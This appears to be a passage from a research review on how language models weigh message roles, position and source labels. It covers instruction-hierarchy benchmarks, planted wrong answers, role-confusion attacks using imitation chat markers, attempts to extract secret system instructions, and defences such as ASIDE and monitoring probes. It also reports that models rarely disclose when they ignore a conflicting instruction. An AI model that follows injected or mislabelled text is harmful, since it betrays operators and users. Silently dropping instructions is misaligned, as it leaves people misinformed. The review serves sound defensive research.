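| Unaltered conversations | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Misleading content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Imitations of Qwen's own markers | 0% | 0% | 100% |
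| Imitations of other markers | 0% | 36% | 100% |

A model that passes a test with one kind of misleading cue may therefore fail completely with the other.

### How models represent their own messages

*Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests the case where style gives no clue to who is speaking. The researchers wrote 150 neutral descriptions with no instructions, role names, or first or second person. They put each one in an assistant, a user or a system message and compared the resulting vectors in 25 open-weight models. The models had not written these texts, so "own message" here means a message with the assistant role.

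For each layer, they calculated

R_A = D_US / ((D_AU + D_AS) / 2),

where D_US is the distance between the vectors for the user and system versions of a text, and D_AU and D_AS are the distances from the assistant version to those two. If the user and system versions are 1 unit apart and the assistant version is 4 units from each, R_A is 0.25. The equivalent ratios for the other two roles are both 1.6, so the assistant version stands apart. Li and colleagues say that a layer carries a "self-index" if R_A is the smallest of the three ratios for at least 80% of the texts they held back for testing. Thirteen of the 25 models had such a layer beyond the first third of the network.

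They also asked each model who had written the message. Qwen3.8-27B answered "you" with a probability of 0.77 for assistant messages and at most 0.07 for the others. Seven models could tell their own messages from the others this way, some only after reasoning, and all seven were among the 13 with a self-index. If the two properties were unrelated, the probability of this overlap would be 0.4%.

Editing the vectors gives stronger evidence that models use the self-index. Li and colleagues found the eight directions per layer along which the assistant and user versions differed most, then gave an assistant message the user version's values along those directions. In all six models they edited, the rate of "you" fell to 7% or less. The reverse edit made models claim user messages as their own, though in one case it closed only 9% of the gap. Neither edit made the models worse at reporting a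 number from the message or at multiplying.

gpt-oss-20b is in both this study and Ye and colleagues' tomato test. Its vectors distinguish assistant messages from others when the text is neutral, so the markers do have a lasting effect on them. Distinctive style can still override it.

The self-index can depend on more than the role name. Qwen3.8-27B's template adds an empty reasoning block to earlier assistant messages. Removing that block reduced the number of layers with a self-index from all 64 to nine, and the probability of "you" from 0.79 to 0.10. The block can therefore determine whether this model identifies its own messages when it answers without reasoning.

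### Whether models side with the user or with themselves

Pan, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *User-Assistant Bias in LLMs*, tested which speaker a model follows when user and assistant messages disagree. In their artificial conversations, the two take turns assigning different numbers to the same letters, or different colours to the same objects. The model then has to give the value. Each speaker has the last word equally often, so a preference for the latest statement cannot produce an overall bias. They define

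bias = (N_user − N_assistant) / (N_user + N_assistant),

where the counts are how often the answer matches each speaker. If 90 answers match the user and 10 match the assistant, the bias is +0.8.

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 came close to that figure, while newer models such as GPT-5 and Claude 4 had little or no bias. Among 26 open-weight models, base models, which have had no conversational training, were neutral. Instruction-tuned models strongly favoured the user, and reasoning models favoured the user only weakly.

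Fine-tuning experiments on two models suggest why. Training on human preferences between answers increased the bias towards the user, and training on written-out reasoning reduced it. A few hundred steps of training on the artificial conversations could shift the bias in either direction. According to the published version of the paper (Pan et al., 2026), the shift carried over to debates about philosophy, facts and policy.

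A bias towards the user is not necessarily a mistake in this test, because the values are arbitrary and a user who says that x is 5 may be entitled to set its value. In the kettle conversation, the customer is also the better source for the purchase date, though not for the shop's rules.

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, placed objectively wrong claims, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's own reasoning and asked the model to check its work. In other versions, they also repeated the claim word for word in a user message, a tool message or a system message labelled as memory. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of these versions significantly increased how often the model explicitly rejected the claim, by 23 to 93 percentage points.

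Chen and colleagues attribute this to the role, but the baseline did not repeat the claim, so repetition could also have helped. A fairer comparison uses only the versions that did repeat it. On 30 maths problems, Llama-3.3-70B rejected the claim 60% of the time when it came from the user, 87% when it came from memory, and only 3% when it came from a calculator tool. GPT-4o's rates were all between 83% and 90%. Role can have a large effect, but not in every model, and the "memory" and "calculator" labels may also have contributed. Models pointed out errors more often, but their final answers did not improve. They often answered correctly without mentioning the mistake.

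### From representation to behaviour

A successful probe shows that information is present in a model's vectors, but not that the model uses it. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave models contradictory formatting instructions in the system and user messages. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system message in only 10% of trials. Yet a probe on its vectors just before the reply predicted which instruction it would follow with 97% accuracy, counting both outcomes equally. Predictions based only on which instructions conflicted and how they were worded reached 80%.

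The probe may detect a decision the model has already made about which side to follow. Any model that sometimes follows each side must represent that decision somehow, so the 97% result doesn't show that the model represents the system message as having more authority.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues also tried to change the outcome by adding a probe's direction to the vectors while the model wrote. On four conflicts, adding the average of four separate probes raised compliance with the system message from 13% to 53%. Adding the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised it only to 16%, so the most accurate probe may not identify a cause.

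An edit that changes a model's behaviour may change more than intended. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, found a direction that separates the user's perspective from the assistant's. Strengthening it made models that play users act more like users, but it could also exaggerate user-like behaviour and override the particular person a model was meant to play.

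Ye et al. and Edelman et al. also report successful attacks that exploit role confusion. In Ye et al.'s tests, the probe's readings predicted which attempts would succeed.

### Marking roles more firmly

Training a model on conversations with role markers does not ensure that it learns to use them. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to follow the system message and treat user text only as data. When they swapped the contents of the two messages, the outputs barely changed, which suggests that the model was identifying instructions by the type of task. After they added swapped examples to the training data, the model relied on another shortcut, treating whatever came first as the instruction. Putting a general sentence before the real instruction cut its success rate on one test from 100% to below 50%.

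Wang and colleagues therefore changed the position numbers the model receives with its tokens. If the last system token has position k, the first user token gets k + 1 + d instead of k + 1, where the gap d is 256 or 512. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B resisted hostile user messages in the two hardest of their four tests.

| Fine-tuning | Kept its instructions secret | Refused access without the password |
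|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33% | 33% |
| With retrained marker tokens | 35% | 32% |
| With a gap in position numbers | 62% | 37% |
| With swapped examples, no gap | 96% | 72% |

Swapped examples helped more than the gap, but the gap helped further when Wang and colleagues combined the two methods and put general sentences before the main instruction. The gap had little effect on the model's performance with ordinary inputs.

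ASIDE (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) marks every token instead of just the boundaries. A token normally enters the first layer with the same vector whatever its role. ASIDE rotates the vectors of data tokens by 90 degrees, turning each pair of numbers (a, b) into (−b, a). Zverev and colleagues then fine-tune the model to use the difference. To test the method, they put an extra instruction in either the instructions or the data. A model scores well if it carries out the extra instruction only when it appears in the instructions.

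Compared with ordinary markers, ASIDE raised this score by 12 to 44 percentage points in models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, mostly with little effect on answer quality. An earlier method that adds a learned vector to data tokens gave no consistent improvement. ASIDE also made attacks less successful without any training against them, but on one benchmark they still succeeded 28% of the time on average, down from 46%. It distinguishes only two categories, and the harness must identify the data in advance.

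*Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026) proposes a larger change, in which each role has its own stream of tokens and the model reads and writes several streams in parallel. Edelman and colleagues point out that no one has tested either this design or the gap in position numbers with imitation markers.

Their own remedy monitors the model without changing it. The harness knows the true role of every message, so it can raise an alarm when a probe finds that the model represents part of a tool result as coming from another speaker. They trained the probe on conversations made of random tokens so that it could not use content as a clue. On Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B, it detected more than 99% of the role-confusion attacks in their tests without a false alarm. It cannot detect attacks that work without role confusion, and it needs access to the model's vectors, which providers of closed models do not normally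 give to application builders.

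## Position, role and label tested separately

Suppose the shop's developer message tells the model to answer formally, and the kettle customer asks for a casual reply. If the model answers formally, the reason could be that the shop's instruction came first, that it had the developer role, or that it read like a company policy. In most applications the developer's instruction has all three properties, so comparing a system prompt with a user message can't show which one mattered.

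### The intended ranking

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) proposed that when two instructions conflict, a model should follow the one whose role ranks higher. They compare a language model to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges, so that a stranger's text has as much power as the owner's. Operating systems solved this problem with levels of access. Their ranking for models puts system messages above user messages, and user messages above tool output, so the shop's customer would get a formal reply.

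OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models to rank system messages over developer messages and developer messages over user messages. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) introduced IH-Challenge, a dataset for training models to follow such a ranking. Fine-tuning GPT-5-Mini on it raised the model's average on 16 robustness tests from 84.1% to 94.1%, according to Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*

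Models nevertheless often break the ranking in benchmarks. To find out why, Laddha and colleagues built WHOWINS, a benchmark that keeps the wording of conflicting instructions fixed and varies how they reach the model. In one scenario, the model has to write the account data that a web service returns, and five sources each ask for a different style of field name.

| Source | Role | Label above the instruction | Style requested |
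|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | system | "Operator policy for this deployment." | camelCase |
| Repository configuration | system (same message) | "Repository configuration for this workspace." | PascalCase |
| User | user | none | kebab-case |
| Tool result | tool | "Returned by the config_read tool." | SCREAMING_SNAKE_CASE |
| Saved note | user | "Your saved note from an earlier session." | snake_case |

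Qwen3-8B used SCREAMING_SNAKE_CASE, so it followed the tool result, which the hierarchy ranks lowest.

The benchmark has 1,080 scenarios. The instructions conflict over which tool to call, where to write a file, how to format an answer, in what order to take three steps, or whether to refuse an action. A program checks which instruction each reply followed. Laddha and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models from the Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 and gpt-oss families. They ran the Qwen models with thinking off and on, which makes 26 combinations of model and mode, and collected 1,887,356 replies. Unless stated otherwise, their percentages count only replies that followed exactly one of the conflicting instructions.

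### One message or two

Laddha and colleagues used 270 scenarios in which the user's instruction conflicted with the saved note. Both the instruction and the note had the user role and came before the task. The researchers put them either in the same message as the task or in two separate messages, and tried both orders.

The models followed the first instruction in 72% to 95% of replies when the instructions were in one message, but in only 23% to 63% when they were in separate messages. For Qwen3-14B without thinking, the rate fell from 85% to 26%, although the two contexts differed only in the markers between the messages.

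The table shows how often models followed the first of two conflicting instructions in this test and in a larger set of conflicts. In the larger set, the task could come before, between or after the instructions. For gpt-oss, "system" here means the developer message.

| Where the two instructions were | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same user message | 72–90% | 80–95% | 75–76% |
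| Separate user messages, task last | 25–48% | 23–63% | 53% |
| Separate user or tool messages, task anywhere | 11–31% | 19–40% | 42–49% |
| First in the system message, second in a user or tool message | 6–17% | 12–42% | 63–76% |

The boundary between messages may matter so much because a later message can reflect a change of mind, whereas two instructions in one message are given at the same time. Laddha and colleagues similarly suggest that a model may read instructions placed after the task as corrections. On Qwen 3, the later instruction's advantage was 17 to 29 points smaller when both instructions came before the task. Including the task's position also improved their forecasts of conflicts among three or more instructions.

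Many benchmarks that test conflicting instructions put both instructions in a single prompt, so their results may not apply to agents, which usually receive instructions in separate messages.

The apparent difference in the last row of the table, where gpt-oss follows the hierarchy and Qwen does not, is partly due to which replies count. The gpt-oss models often took no action, for example because they asked a question instead. If such replies count as failures to follow the system instruction, the rate falls to 51% for gpt-oss-120b and 35% for gpt-oss-20b, and the best Qwen 3.5 result is also 35%. The remaining gap would fit OpenAI's training, but it can't be credited to training alone because the families also differ in chat format.

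Models followed the lower part of the hierarchy, which ranks users above tools, somewhat better. When a user instruction conflicted with a tool result, and each came first equally often, models followed the user in 53% to 79% of replies. But even without a conflict, most models carried out an instruction more often when it came from the user than when a tool returned it. Some of the preference for the user may therefore be a general reluctance to act on tool output.

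### The same policy with and without the system role

To separate role from position, Laddha and colleagues put the operator's instruction either in a real system message or as the same labelled text in a user message, and placed it either before or after the competing instruction. The task always came last. The table shows how often four configurations followed the operator's instruction, across all types of task.

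| Model | System message, first | Labelled user message, first | System message, second | Labelled user message, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no thinking | 9% | 25% | 51% | 68% |
| Qwen3-14B, thinking | 22% | 27% | 64% | 63% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, thinking | 42% | 47% | not possible | 60% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 75% | 68% | 88% | 54% |

For Qwen3-14B, moving the policy after the competing instruction helped far more than giving it the system role, which helped little or did harm. For gpt-oss-120b, the system role helped, especially when the policy came second, but the policy with that role was less effective second than first. Qwen 3.5's template rejects a system message that isn't first.

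In tasks that required calling a tool or writing a file, a policy that came first was 6 to 49 points less effective with the real role in all 26 combinations, including both gpt-oss models. Laddha and colleagues noticed this pattern in half the scenarios and then tested it on the other half, so it is unlikely to result from searching through the data.

The cause may be closeness to the tool definitions rather than the role. All three chat formats put these definitions in the system or developer part of the context, so a policy with the real role sits next to them, whereas the labelled version comes after them. Laddha and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot separate the two explanations. No model showed a reliable loss in formatting tasks, which need no tools. But tasks about the order of steps or refusing an action also come with tool definitions, and there the real role raised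 gpt-oss's compliance by 19 to 26 points, so being near tool definitions does not always weaken a policy.

Putting the policy after the competing text raised compliance by 20 to 48 points on Qwen 3 and by 12 to 20 on gpt-oss, so an application builder could use that order. Even then, Qwen 3 followed the policy more than half the time in only three of its ten combinations. An attacker whose text comes last gets the same advantage.

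These instructions were mostly single lines, and real system prompts are longer. In 50 scenarios, Laddha and colleagues embedded each instruction in realistic text, such as an operator prompt of about 200 words. The share of replies that followed the operator fell from 85% to 70% for gpt-oss-120b and from 76% to 46% for gpt-oss-20b. It fell from 47% to 15% for Qwen3.5-122B without thinking, but rose for some other Qwen configurations. The competing instructions were embedded too, so the drop doesn't come simply from making one side's instruction harder to find.

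Models can follow a ranking stated in the context. In another test, each of two instructions carried a number from 1 to 6, and a rule in the system message gave priority to the lower number. Both instructions had the user role and the same label. Qwen3.5-122B followed the rule in 76% of replies without thinking and 95% with thinking, while the smallest Qwen 3 model was close to chance either way. Thinking did not consistently strengthen the effect of the system role itself. When the policy came first, thinking raised compliance at four of five Qwen 3 sizes but lowered it at five of seven Qwen 3.5 sizes.

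Models rarely mentioned the conflict, whichever instruction they followed. A keyword search found a warning or hedge in at most 2.9% of replies to two conflicting instructions, so users seldom learn that the model has ignored one.

### Wrong advice at three positions

A context can also contain a claim that the model should reject. In *Position Matters More Than Channel*, Ni (2026) tested how easily a short note could make Qwen3.5-27B change a correct answer. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, each reduced to four options. The main test used 300 questions that the model had answered correctly in all seven screening runs. The model's thinking mode was off, but it was prompted to write a few sentences of reasoning before answering.

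For each question, the note recommended the wrong option that the model had been most likely to choose. It either stated only the answer ("The answer is B") or added a false argument that another model had written to be as persuasive as possible. The same note appeared at the end of the system message, at the start of the user message, or after the answer options. The first two positions are adjacent but differ in role, while the last two are both in the user message but differ in position.

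Without advice, the model got 0.9% of the questions wrong. The table shows the share it got wrong with advice, averaged over two speakers and two levels of certainty.

| Advice | End of system message | Start of user message | After the options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare note | 10.9% | 14.3% | 21.7% |
| Note with a false argument | 61.7% | 67.2% | 40.4% |

The bare note did most harm just before the model answered, and the argued note did most harm before the question. Ni measures how far the argument changes the effect of position as

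(e_before − e_after) with argument − (e_before − e_after) without argument,

where e is the error rate before the question or after the options. With the figures for the user message, this is (67.2 − 40.4) − (14.3 − 21.7), or about 34 points.

Ni does not test why an early argument is so harmful. One possible reason is the causal mask, which lets a model process the question and options in light of an argument only if the argument comes first.

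Moving the note from the system message to the start of the user message changed its role but kept nearly the same position, and made a difference of only 3 to 6 points. The note did slightly less harm in the system message. If the model treated the note as an instruction, the instruction hierarchy would predict more harm there.

With an independently written prompt, the error rate for the note containing an argument was 61.5% when the note came at the start of the user message and 37.4% when it came after the options, similar to the results with the original wording. For the bare note, the rates were 12.5% and 15%, a far smaller difference than with the original wording. There is therefore stronger evidence that an argument does more harm when it comes early than that a bare assertion does more harm when it comes late.

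The length of the added text doesn't explain the argument's effect. Adding roughly as many words of everyday sentences about fog or soup after the bare note lowered the error rate by 4 to 7 points. When the note was correct and came with a true explanation, no finished reply contained an error.

### Naming an authority

Ni also varied the note's supposed author. Attributing it to the session organiser or a named professor instead of another participant raised the error rate by about 10 points when the note gave no argument and about 25 when it did. The error rates for the organiser and the professor differed by less than two points.

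Replacing "I think the answer is probably B, but I am not sure" with "The answer is B" raised the error rate by 16 percentage points when the note gave no argument and by 27 when it did. When the note followed the options and gave no argument, the error rate was 6.6% for a hedged note from a participant and 49.9% for an assertive one from the organiser. The error rate reached 90% when the organiser's assertive note included a false argument and came before the question.

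Naming an authority therefore mattered much more than the role of the message that named it. But the effect of authority is less well established than that of position. Ni tested another independently worded prompt, but only with bare notes. The results went in the same direction, but many replies were unfinished and only the effect of certainty was clearly reliable.

### An earlier answer that protects and blocks

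In a second experiment, Ni put the model's own first answer in the context, followed by advice labelled as coming from another participant. The experiment used 100 questions that the model got right in only three to five of the seven screening runs. The advice was right whenever the first answer was wrong, and wrong otherwise.

| What came before the advice | Right answers lost: bare note | Right answers lost: false argument | Wrong answers corrected: bare note | Wrong answers corrected: true explanation |
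|---|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier answer | 27.6% | 40.2% | 80.2% | 95.0% |
| The model's reasoning and answer, as its own turn | 1.9% | 20.5% | 23.3% | 71.4% |
| The same text, quoted as another participant's | 1.0% | 16.1% | 44.8% | 80.0% |
| The model's answer alone, as its own turn | 8.4% | 30.9% | 43.9% | 89.7% |

The earlier reasoning made the model hold on to right and wrong answers alike. Some answers also changed without any advice, so Ni subtracts that rate in each condition:

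Δ(P) = error with advice − error without advice,

where P is what came before the advice. The protection is the difference between Δ with the earlier text and Δ without it. Replaying the reasoning as the model's own turn reduced the harm from a bare wrong note by 22 points and from an argued one by 16. Quoting the same text as someone else's reduced it by almost exactly as much. Most of the protection therefore came from having a worked answer in the context, whoever had supposedly written it. Filler text of the same length had no clear effect.

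After the same subtraction, the model corrected its answer 40 points less often in response to a bare note when wrong reasoning was replayed as its own turn. The estimate is imprecise (interval 15 to 64) because the model had few wrong first answers to correct. When it was given a true explanation instead of a bare note, the drop was small enough to be chance. This suggests that if an assistant has invented a 14-day return period and reasoned from it, a customer may be more likely to correct it by quoting the policy than by just saying "30 days".

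Some of the official answers may have been wrong. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked 827 candidate questions and disputed the official answer to 11% of them. On the questions whose answers it accepted, the protection provided by the model's own reasoning fell to 15 points against the bare note and 10 points against the argument, though the 10-point figure could be due to chance.

### Comparing the results

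Ni tested only Qwen3.5-27B, which Laddha and colleagues also tested. In their tool and file tasks, the model without thinking followed a policy 26 points less often when it was in the system message than when it was labelled user text. In formatting tasks the difference was only 1.5 points and could be due to chance. Like the formatting tasks, Ni's questions involve no tools, so the kind of task could explain why Ni found such a small effect of role.

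The two studies' results on position are also compatible. When two instructions came in separate messages, this model followed the later one in 68% of replies if it came after the task, but followed the first slightly more often if both came before the task. Ni's bare note likewise had the most effect after the question, but Ni's argued note showed the opposite pattern. Neither study shows a general preference for recent text.

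Role can matter even when no instructions conflict. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models up to 160 writing rules, such as words to include or avoid, and asked for a short essay. The rules came before the task whether they were in the system prompt or the user message. With 160 rules, moving them from the system prompt to the user message had the following effects on the share the models followed.

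| Model | Change |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +6.6 points |
| Qwen 35B | +5.1 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | no clear change |
| Qwen 27B | −1.8 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −8.7 points |

When position was similar, role had an effect of less than ten points, as in Ni's test. The direction of the effect differed even between the two Qwen models, so a builder can't infer it from the model's family. Eliav reports the Qwen 27B difference as statistically reliable, but with 80 essays per placement, a difference this small seems to be reliable only if each rule counts as a separate trial. Rules in the same essay can fail together, for example if the model never finishes the essay, so the difference may be due to chance.

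Better compliance also doesn't ensure better results. *SCOPE* (2025) tests an agent with guidelines in either the system prompt or the user prompt on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require research and tools. The agent answered 46.1% of questions correctly with the guidelines in the system prompt and 41.2% with them in the user prompt, although it made about a third fewer errors along the way with the user prompt. The paper suggests that the agent followed guidelines in the user prompt too strictly and stopped exploring too early. The gap in accuracy is modest, and this explanation is untested.

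Liu, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *IHDec*, seem to contradict the results on position. They moved the system prompt to the end of the context for Llama-3.1-8B and measured how much each role influenced the first token of the reply. They calculated the influence of a role R as

I(R) = D(p_full, p_without R),

where the two sets of next-token probabilities come from the full context and from the context without R's text, and D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. In replies that broke the hierarchy, the user's text still had more influence than the system prompt. They conclude that the imbalance comes from role and not from position.

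That conclusion is too strong. In replies that broke the hierarchy, the model followed the user's instruction, so we would expect the user's text to have more influence. The test also doesn't show whether moving the system prompt made the model follow it more often. Qwen 3 followed a system policy much more often when the policy came second, but still usually ignored it, so position can have a large effect even when many failures remain. In the probe tests by Ye and colleagues, position also outweighed the markers for system text.

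In long conversations, the assistant's earlier replies also affect how often the model follows the system prompt. When Liu, Jang and colleagues replaced those replies with a neutral sentence, the model followed the system prompt more often. It followed it even more often when they used replies from a version of the conversation without the conflicting user instructions. A system prompt can therefore lose influence because the context contains examples of the model ignoring it, even if the prompt's position, role and wording stay the same.

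## Labels on supplied text: what it is for and where it came from

Laddha and colleagues sometimes gave models an operator's policy as ordinary user text under the heading "Operator policy for this deployment." Such headings are labels written in ordinary words. A function label, such as "Reference:" or "Example:", identifies what the text is for, and a source label identifies who or what it came from. Anyone who can add text to the context can write a label, but only the harness can insert real role markers.

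### One wrong answer under several labels

Zhu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Large Language Models*, tested function labels on 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, which offers ten answer options. For each question they picked a wrong option at random and put a sentence such as "The answer is (B)", followed by the text of that option, before the question. The sentence, the question and the closing instruction stayed the same, and only the label in front of the sentence changed. For each label ℓ they calculated the adoption rate,

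adoption(ℓ) = (1/n) Σ 1[aᵢ(ℓ) = wᵢ],

where n is the number of questions, aᵢ(ℓ) is the model's answer to question i under that label, wᵢ is the planted wrong option, and the bracket counts 1 when the answer matches the planted option.

GPT-5.5 adopted the planted answer on 95.6% of questions under the label "Instruction:", 80.2% under "Reference:", 71.6% under "Evidence:" and 11.4% under "Example:". On 421 of the 500 questions it adopted the answer under "Instruction:" but not under "Example:", and it never did the reverse. Three other models showed the same broad pattern.

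| Model | Right answers with nothing planted | Adoption, no label | Adoption, "Instruction:" | Adoption, "Example:" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 72.4% | 95.6% | 11.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 77.4% | 44.6% | 74.8% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.0% | 61.0% | 81.2% | 7.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 29.4% | 73.4% | 85.4% | 32.0% |

A model that ignored the planted sentence would still sometimes choose the planted option by mistake. If Qwen2.5-7B spread its usual errors evenly over the nine wrong options, this would happen on about 6% of questions, so the 7.8% under "Example:" is close to the rate expected with no adoption. For Llama-3-8B the same calculation gives 8%, far below the 32% that Zhu and colleagues measured.

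A model can have a high adoption rate without judging the supplied sentence to be true. It can reasonably read "Instruction: The answer is (B)" as a request to reply "B", and "Example: The answer is (B)" as only an illustration of the reply format. Comparing "Reference:" with no label largely avoids this problem. For GPT-5.5, the difference was 8 points when it answered with a letter and 61 points when Zhu and colleagues removed the letters and asked for a short phrase. The difference grew because adoption without a label fell to 15.2%, while adoption under "Reference:" stayed at 76%.

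### What the label changes

Zhu and colleagues tested whether a label works as a simple trigger word by putting one label inside another. In this run, GPT-5.5 adopted the planted answer 82.6% of the time under "Reference:" alone and 11% under "Example:" alone. The rate was 28.2% with a reference inside an example, 26.2% with an example inside a reference, and 5.8% with an instruction inside an example. "Reference:" and "Instruction:" therefore don't raise adoption in every position. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the outer label limits the scope of the inner one. But the rate was nearly the same whether "Reference:" or "Example:" was the outer label, which would also happen if "Example:" lowered adoption from either position.

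Even a meaningless label can raise adoption. Llama-3-8B adopted the planted answer 88.4% of the time under the invented word "Zorple:", more than under any other label and 15 points more than with no label. A word and a colon may be enough to make this model treat the sentence as something to use.

The labels change which option the model favors before it writes anything. For Qwen2.5-7B, Zhu and colleagues subtracted the log-probability of the right option from that of the planted one at the point where the answer begins. The average difference was +9.2 under "Instruction:", +9.1 under "Reference:" and −5.7 under "Example:". A difference of +9.2 means the planted option is about 10,000 times as probable as the right one, while −5.7 means the right one is about 300 times as probable as the planted one.

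Other parts of the prompt can strengthen or weaken the effect. A closing instruction to answer "based on the reference above" raised GPT-5.5's adoption to 99.6% under "Reference:" and to 26.8% under "Example:". When the planted answer came inside a sentence about a background passage, which is closer to what retrieval software supplies, adoption was 39% under both "Reference:" and "Instruction:" and 23% under "Example:". That 16-point gap is still large, though it is a fifth of the headline figure.

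On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, GPT-5.5 never adopted the answer from a misleading "previous solution", and DeepSeek Chat adopted a more direct hint 7.5% of the time. Adoption was so rare that a label could change almost nothing. Zhu and colleagues suggest that models are less likely to adopt a planted answer when they have to work out their own. But these problems are also very easy for GPT-5.5, and models do adopt wrong results in arithmetic that is harder for them.

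### A value from a tool or from a user

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, gave models multi-step calculations, each with a proposed result that came either as a tool's output or in a sentence from the user. For 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127, the proposed result might be 137. They focused mainly on problems that a model solved in 10% to 90% of unaided attempts.

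All nine models in this test, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, adopted the wrong value more often when it came from a tool. This raised the odds of adoption about 3 times for Qwen3-4B and about 100 times for Llama-3.1-70B. Multiplying the odds by 100 would raise an adoption rate of 9% to 91%. Whether the tool was called a calculator, Python or a maths evaluator made little difference.

The user's wording mattered much more than the name of the tool. All nine models adopted the value more often after "my calculator showed" than after "I believe the answer is", with a median difference of 17.6 percentage points, even though they had no way to verify that the user had used a calculator.

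Laddha and colleagues found that models followed instructions from the user more readily than instructions from a tool. This is compatible with the results of Kawada and Kellis, who tested facts rather than instructions. A model can reasonably rely on a calculator for a number without following instructions in its output. The results of Chen, Su and colleagues also fit, since Llama-3.3-70B rejected a wrong claim far less often when a calculator tool repeated it than when the user did.

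Being able to check a proposed answer did little to stop models from using a wrong one. Kawada and Kellis also used logic puzzles in which a model has to assign true or false to several statements so that every rule holds. They first asked twelve models whether a proposed assignment was valid, then offered the same assignment as evidence in a separate trial. The models used 93% to 100% of the invalid assignments that they had correctly rejected.

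### The supposed author

A harness can also label a text as the model's own. Satla and Nagaraj gave models the same proposed answer and attributed it to the model, to another model or to nobody. Forty model versions, run at a temperature of 0.7, rated the answer's reliability 0.105 points higher on a seven-point scale when it was labelled as their own than when it was labelled as another model's (interval 0.058 to 0.157). Compared with leaving the answer anonymous, labelling it as the model's own raised the rating by 0.058 points and labelling it as another model's lowered it by 0.047, though the second difference could be due to chance.

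Models were no less likely to correct a mistake when a label called it their own, at least in these tests. When the temperature was matched, all 34 versions corrected every wrong answer under either label. Perfect scores leave no room for an effect to appear, so the harder test on 60 public questions is more informative. When the proposed answer was wrong, final accuracy under the two labels differed by 0.1 percentage points for one group of versions and by 1.5 and 0.2 points for two others, and all three differences could be due to chance. This fits Ni's finding that a worked answer protected the model against bad advice about equally well regardless of who was said to have written it. Satla and Nagaraj point out, however, that even a tiny shift in ratings could matter when a system ranks two close answers.

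Some models agree less with a statement when told that they wrote it. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025), o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral wrote 4,800 statements on 24 social and political topics. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement under ten attributions, including one with no author, which gave 192,000 ratings. Three of the four agreed less with statements attributed to themselves than with anonymous ones, and o3-mini agreed slightly more.

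Nationality labels had the largest effects. All four models agreed less with a statement when it was attributed to "a person from China". For politics and international relations, agreement was lower than for the anonymous version by 24.4 points for DeepSeek Reasoner, 14.2 for Grok 2, 4.5 for Mistral and 2.6 for o3-mini, though Mistral's drop could be due to chance.

In one example, DeepSeek Reasoner gave a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence an agreement score of 85% when it was attributed to "a person", but 0% when it was attributed to a person from China. In its reasoning, the model noted that a Chinese person would be expected to support the principle that Taiwan is part of China. This suggests that it was judging whether the statement suited its supposed author rather than whether it was right. On the war in Gaza, the same model agreed slightly more with statements attributed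 to a Chinese person, by 1.2 points, so the effect depends on the topic. The four models are now old, and newer ones may respond differently.

### Institutions, individuals and repetition

A model may have read a great deal about a real newspaper during training. To study types of source without this complication, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, invented both the sources and the facts. They showed 13 open-weight models two tables about the same fictional person, product or event. The tables disagreed on one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between the two values. The researchers measured the effect of the sources as

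shift = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named),

where P(A) is the probability of choosing the value in table A. They averaged it over 7,440 conflicts, with the tables in both orders.

The models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. Text with any named source had an advantage over text marked "No source available". All the models gave more weight to newspapers with a higher circulation and to users with more followers. Academic titles, gender and age had only weak effects. Most models slightly favoured women and older people.

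A model's answer about which source is more credible does not reliably predict these choices. Schuster and colleagues compared stated and actual preferences in 195 combinations of model and source pair. The stated preference was in the same direction as the actual one but stronger in 139 combinations, and in the opposite direction in 38.

Repetition could overturn the ranking. When the same social media user's table appeared twice and the government's table once, all 13 models chose the user's version more often, by about 30 points on average, although the second copy added no information. When Schuster and colleagues instead named two different users above a single table, the models still preferred the government. The models therefore responded to repeated text and not to the number of people who vouched for it, whereas a careful reader would ignore the repetition and consider how many people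 vouched for the table.

An instruction to consider credibility and disregard repetition helped but usually didn't restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B to give the same answer probabilities with and without a repeated table. This training, combined with an instruction to consider the sources, cut the effect of repetition from 33 points to 7 in conflicts between governments and social media users.

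### Named publishers and shops

When a label names a real source, a model's response can depend on what it has learned about that source. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on pairs of articles that had the same meaning but were labelled with different outlets, asking which had the higher journalistic standards. Larger models such as GPT-4.1-Mini and Phi-4 strongly preferred some outlets and largely agreed on which. The smallest Llama and Qwen models had weak preferences. Khan and colleagues suggest that small models have less capacity to absorb reputations from their training data, so a model that responds weakly to labels may not know the sources, rather than be reading the articles carefully.

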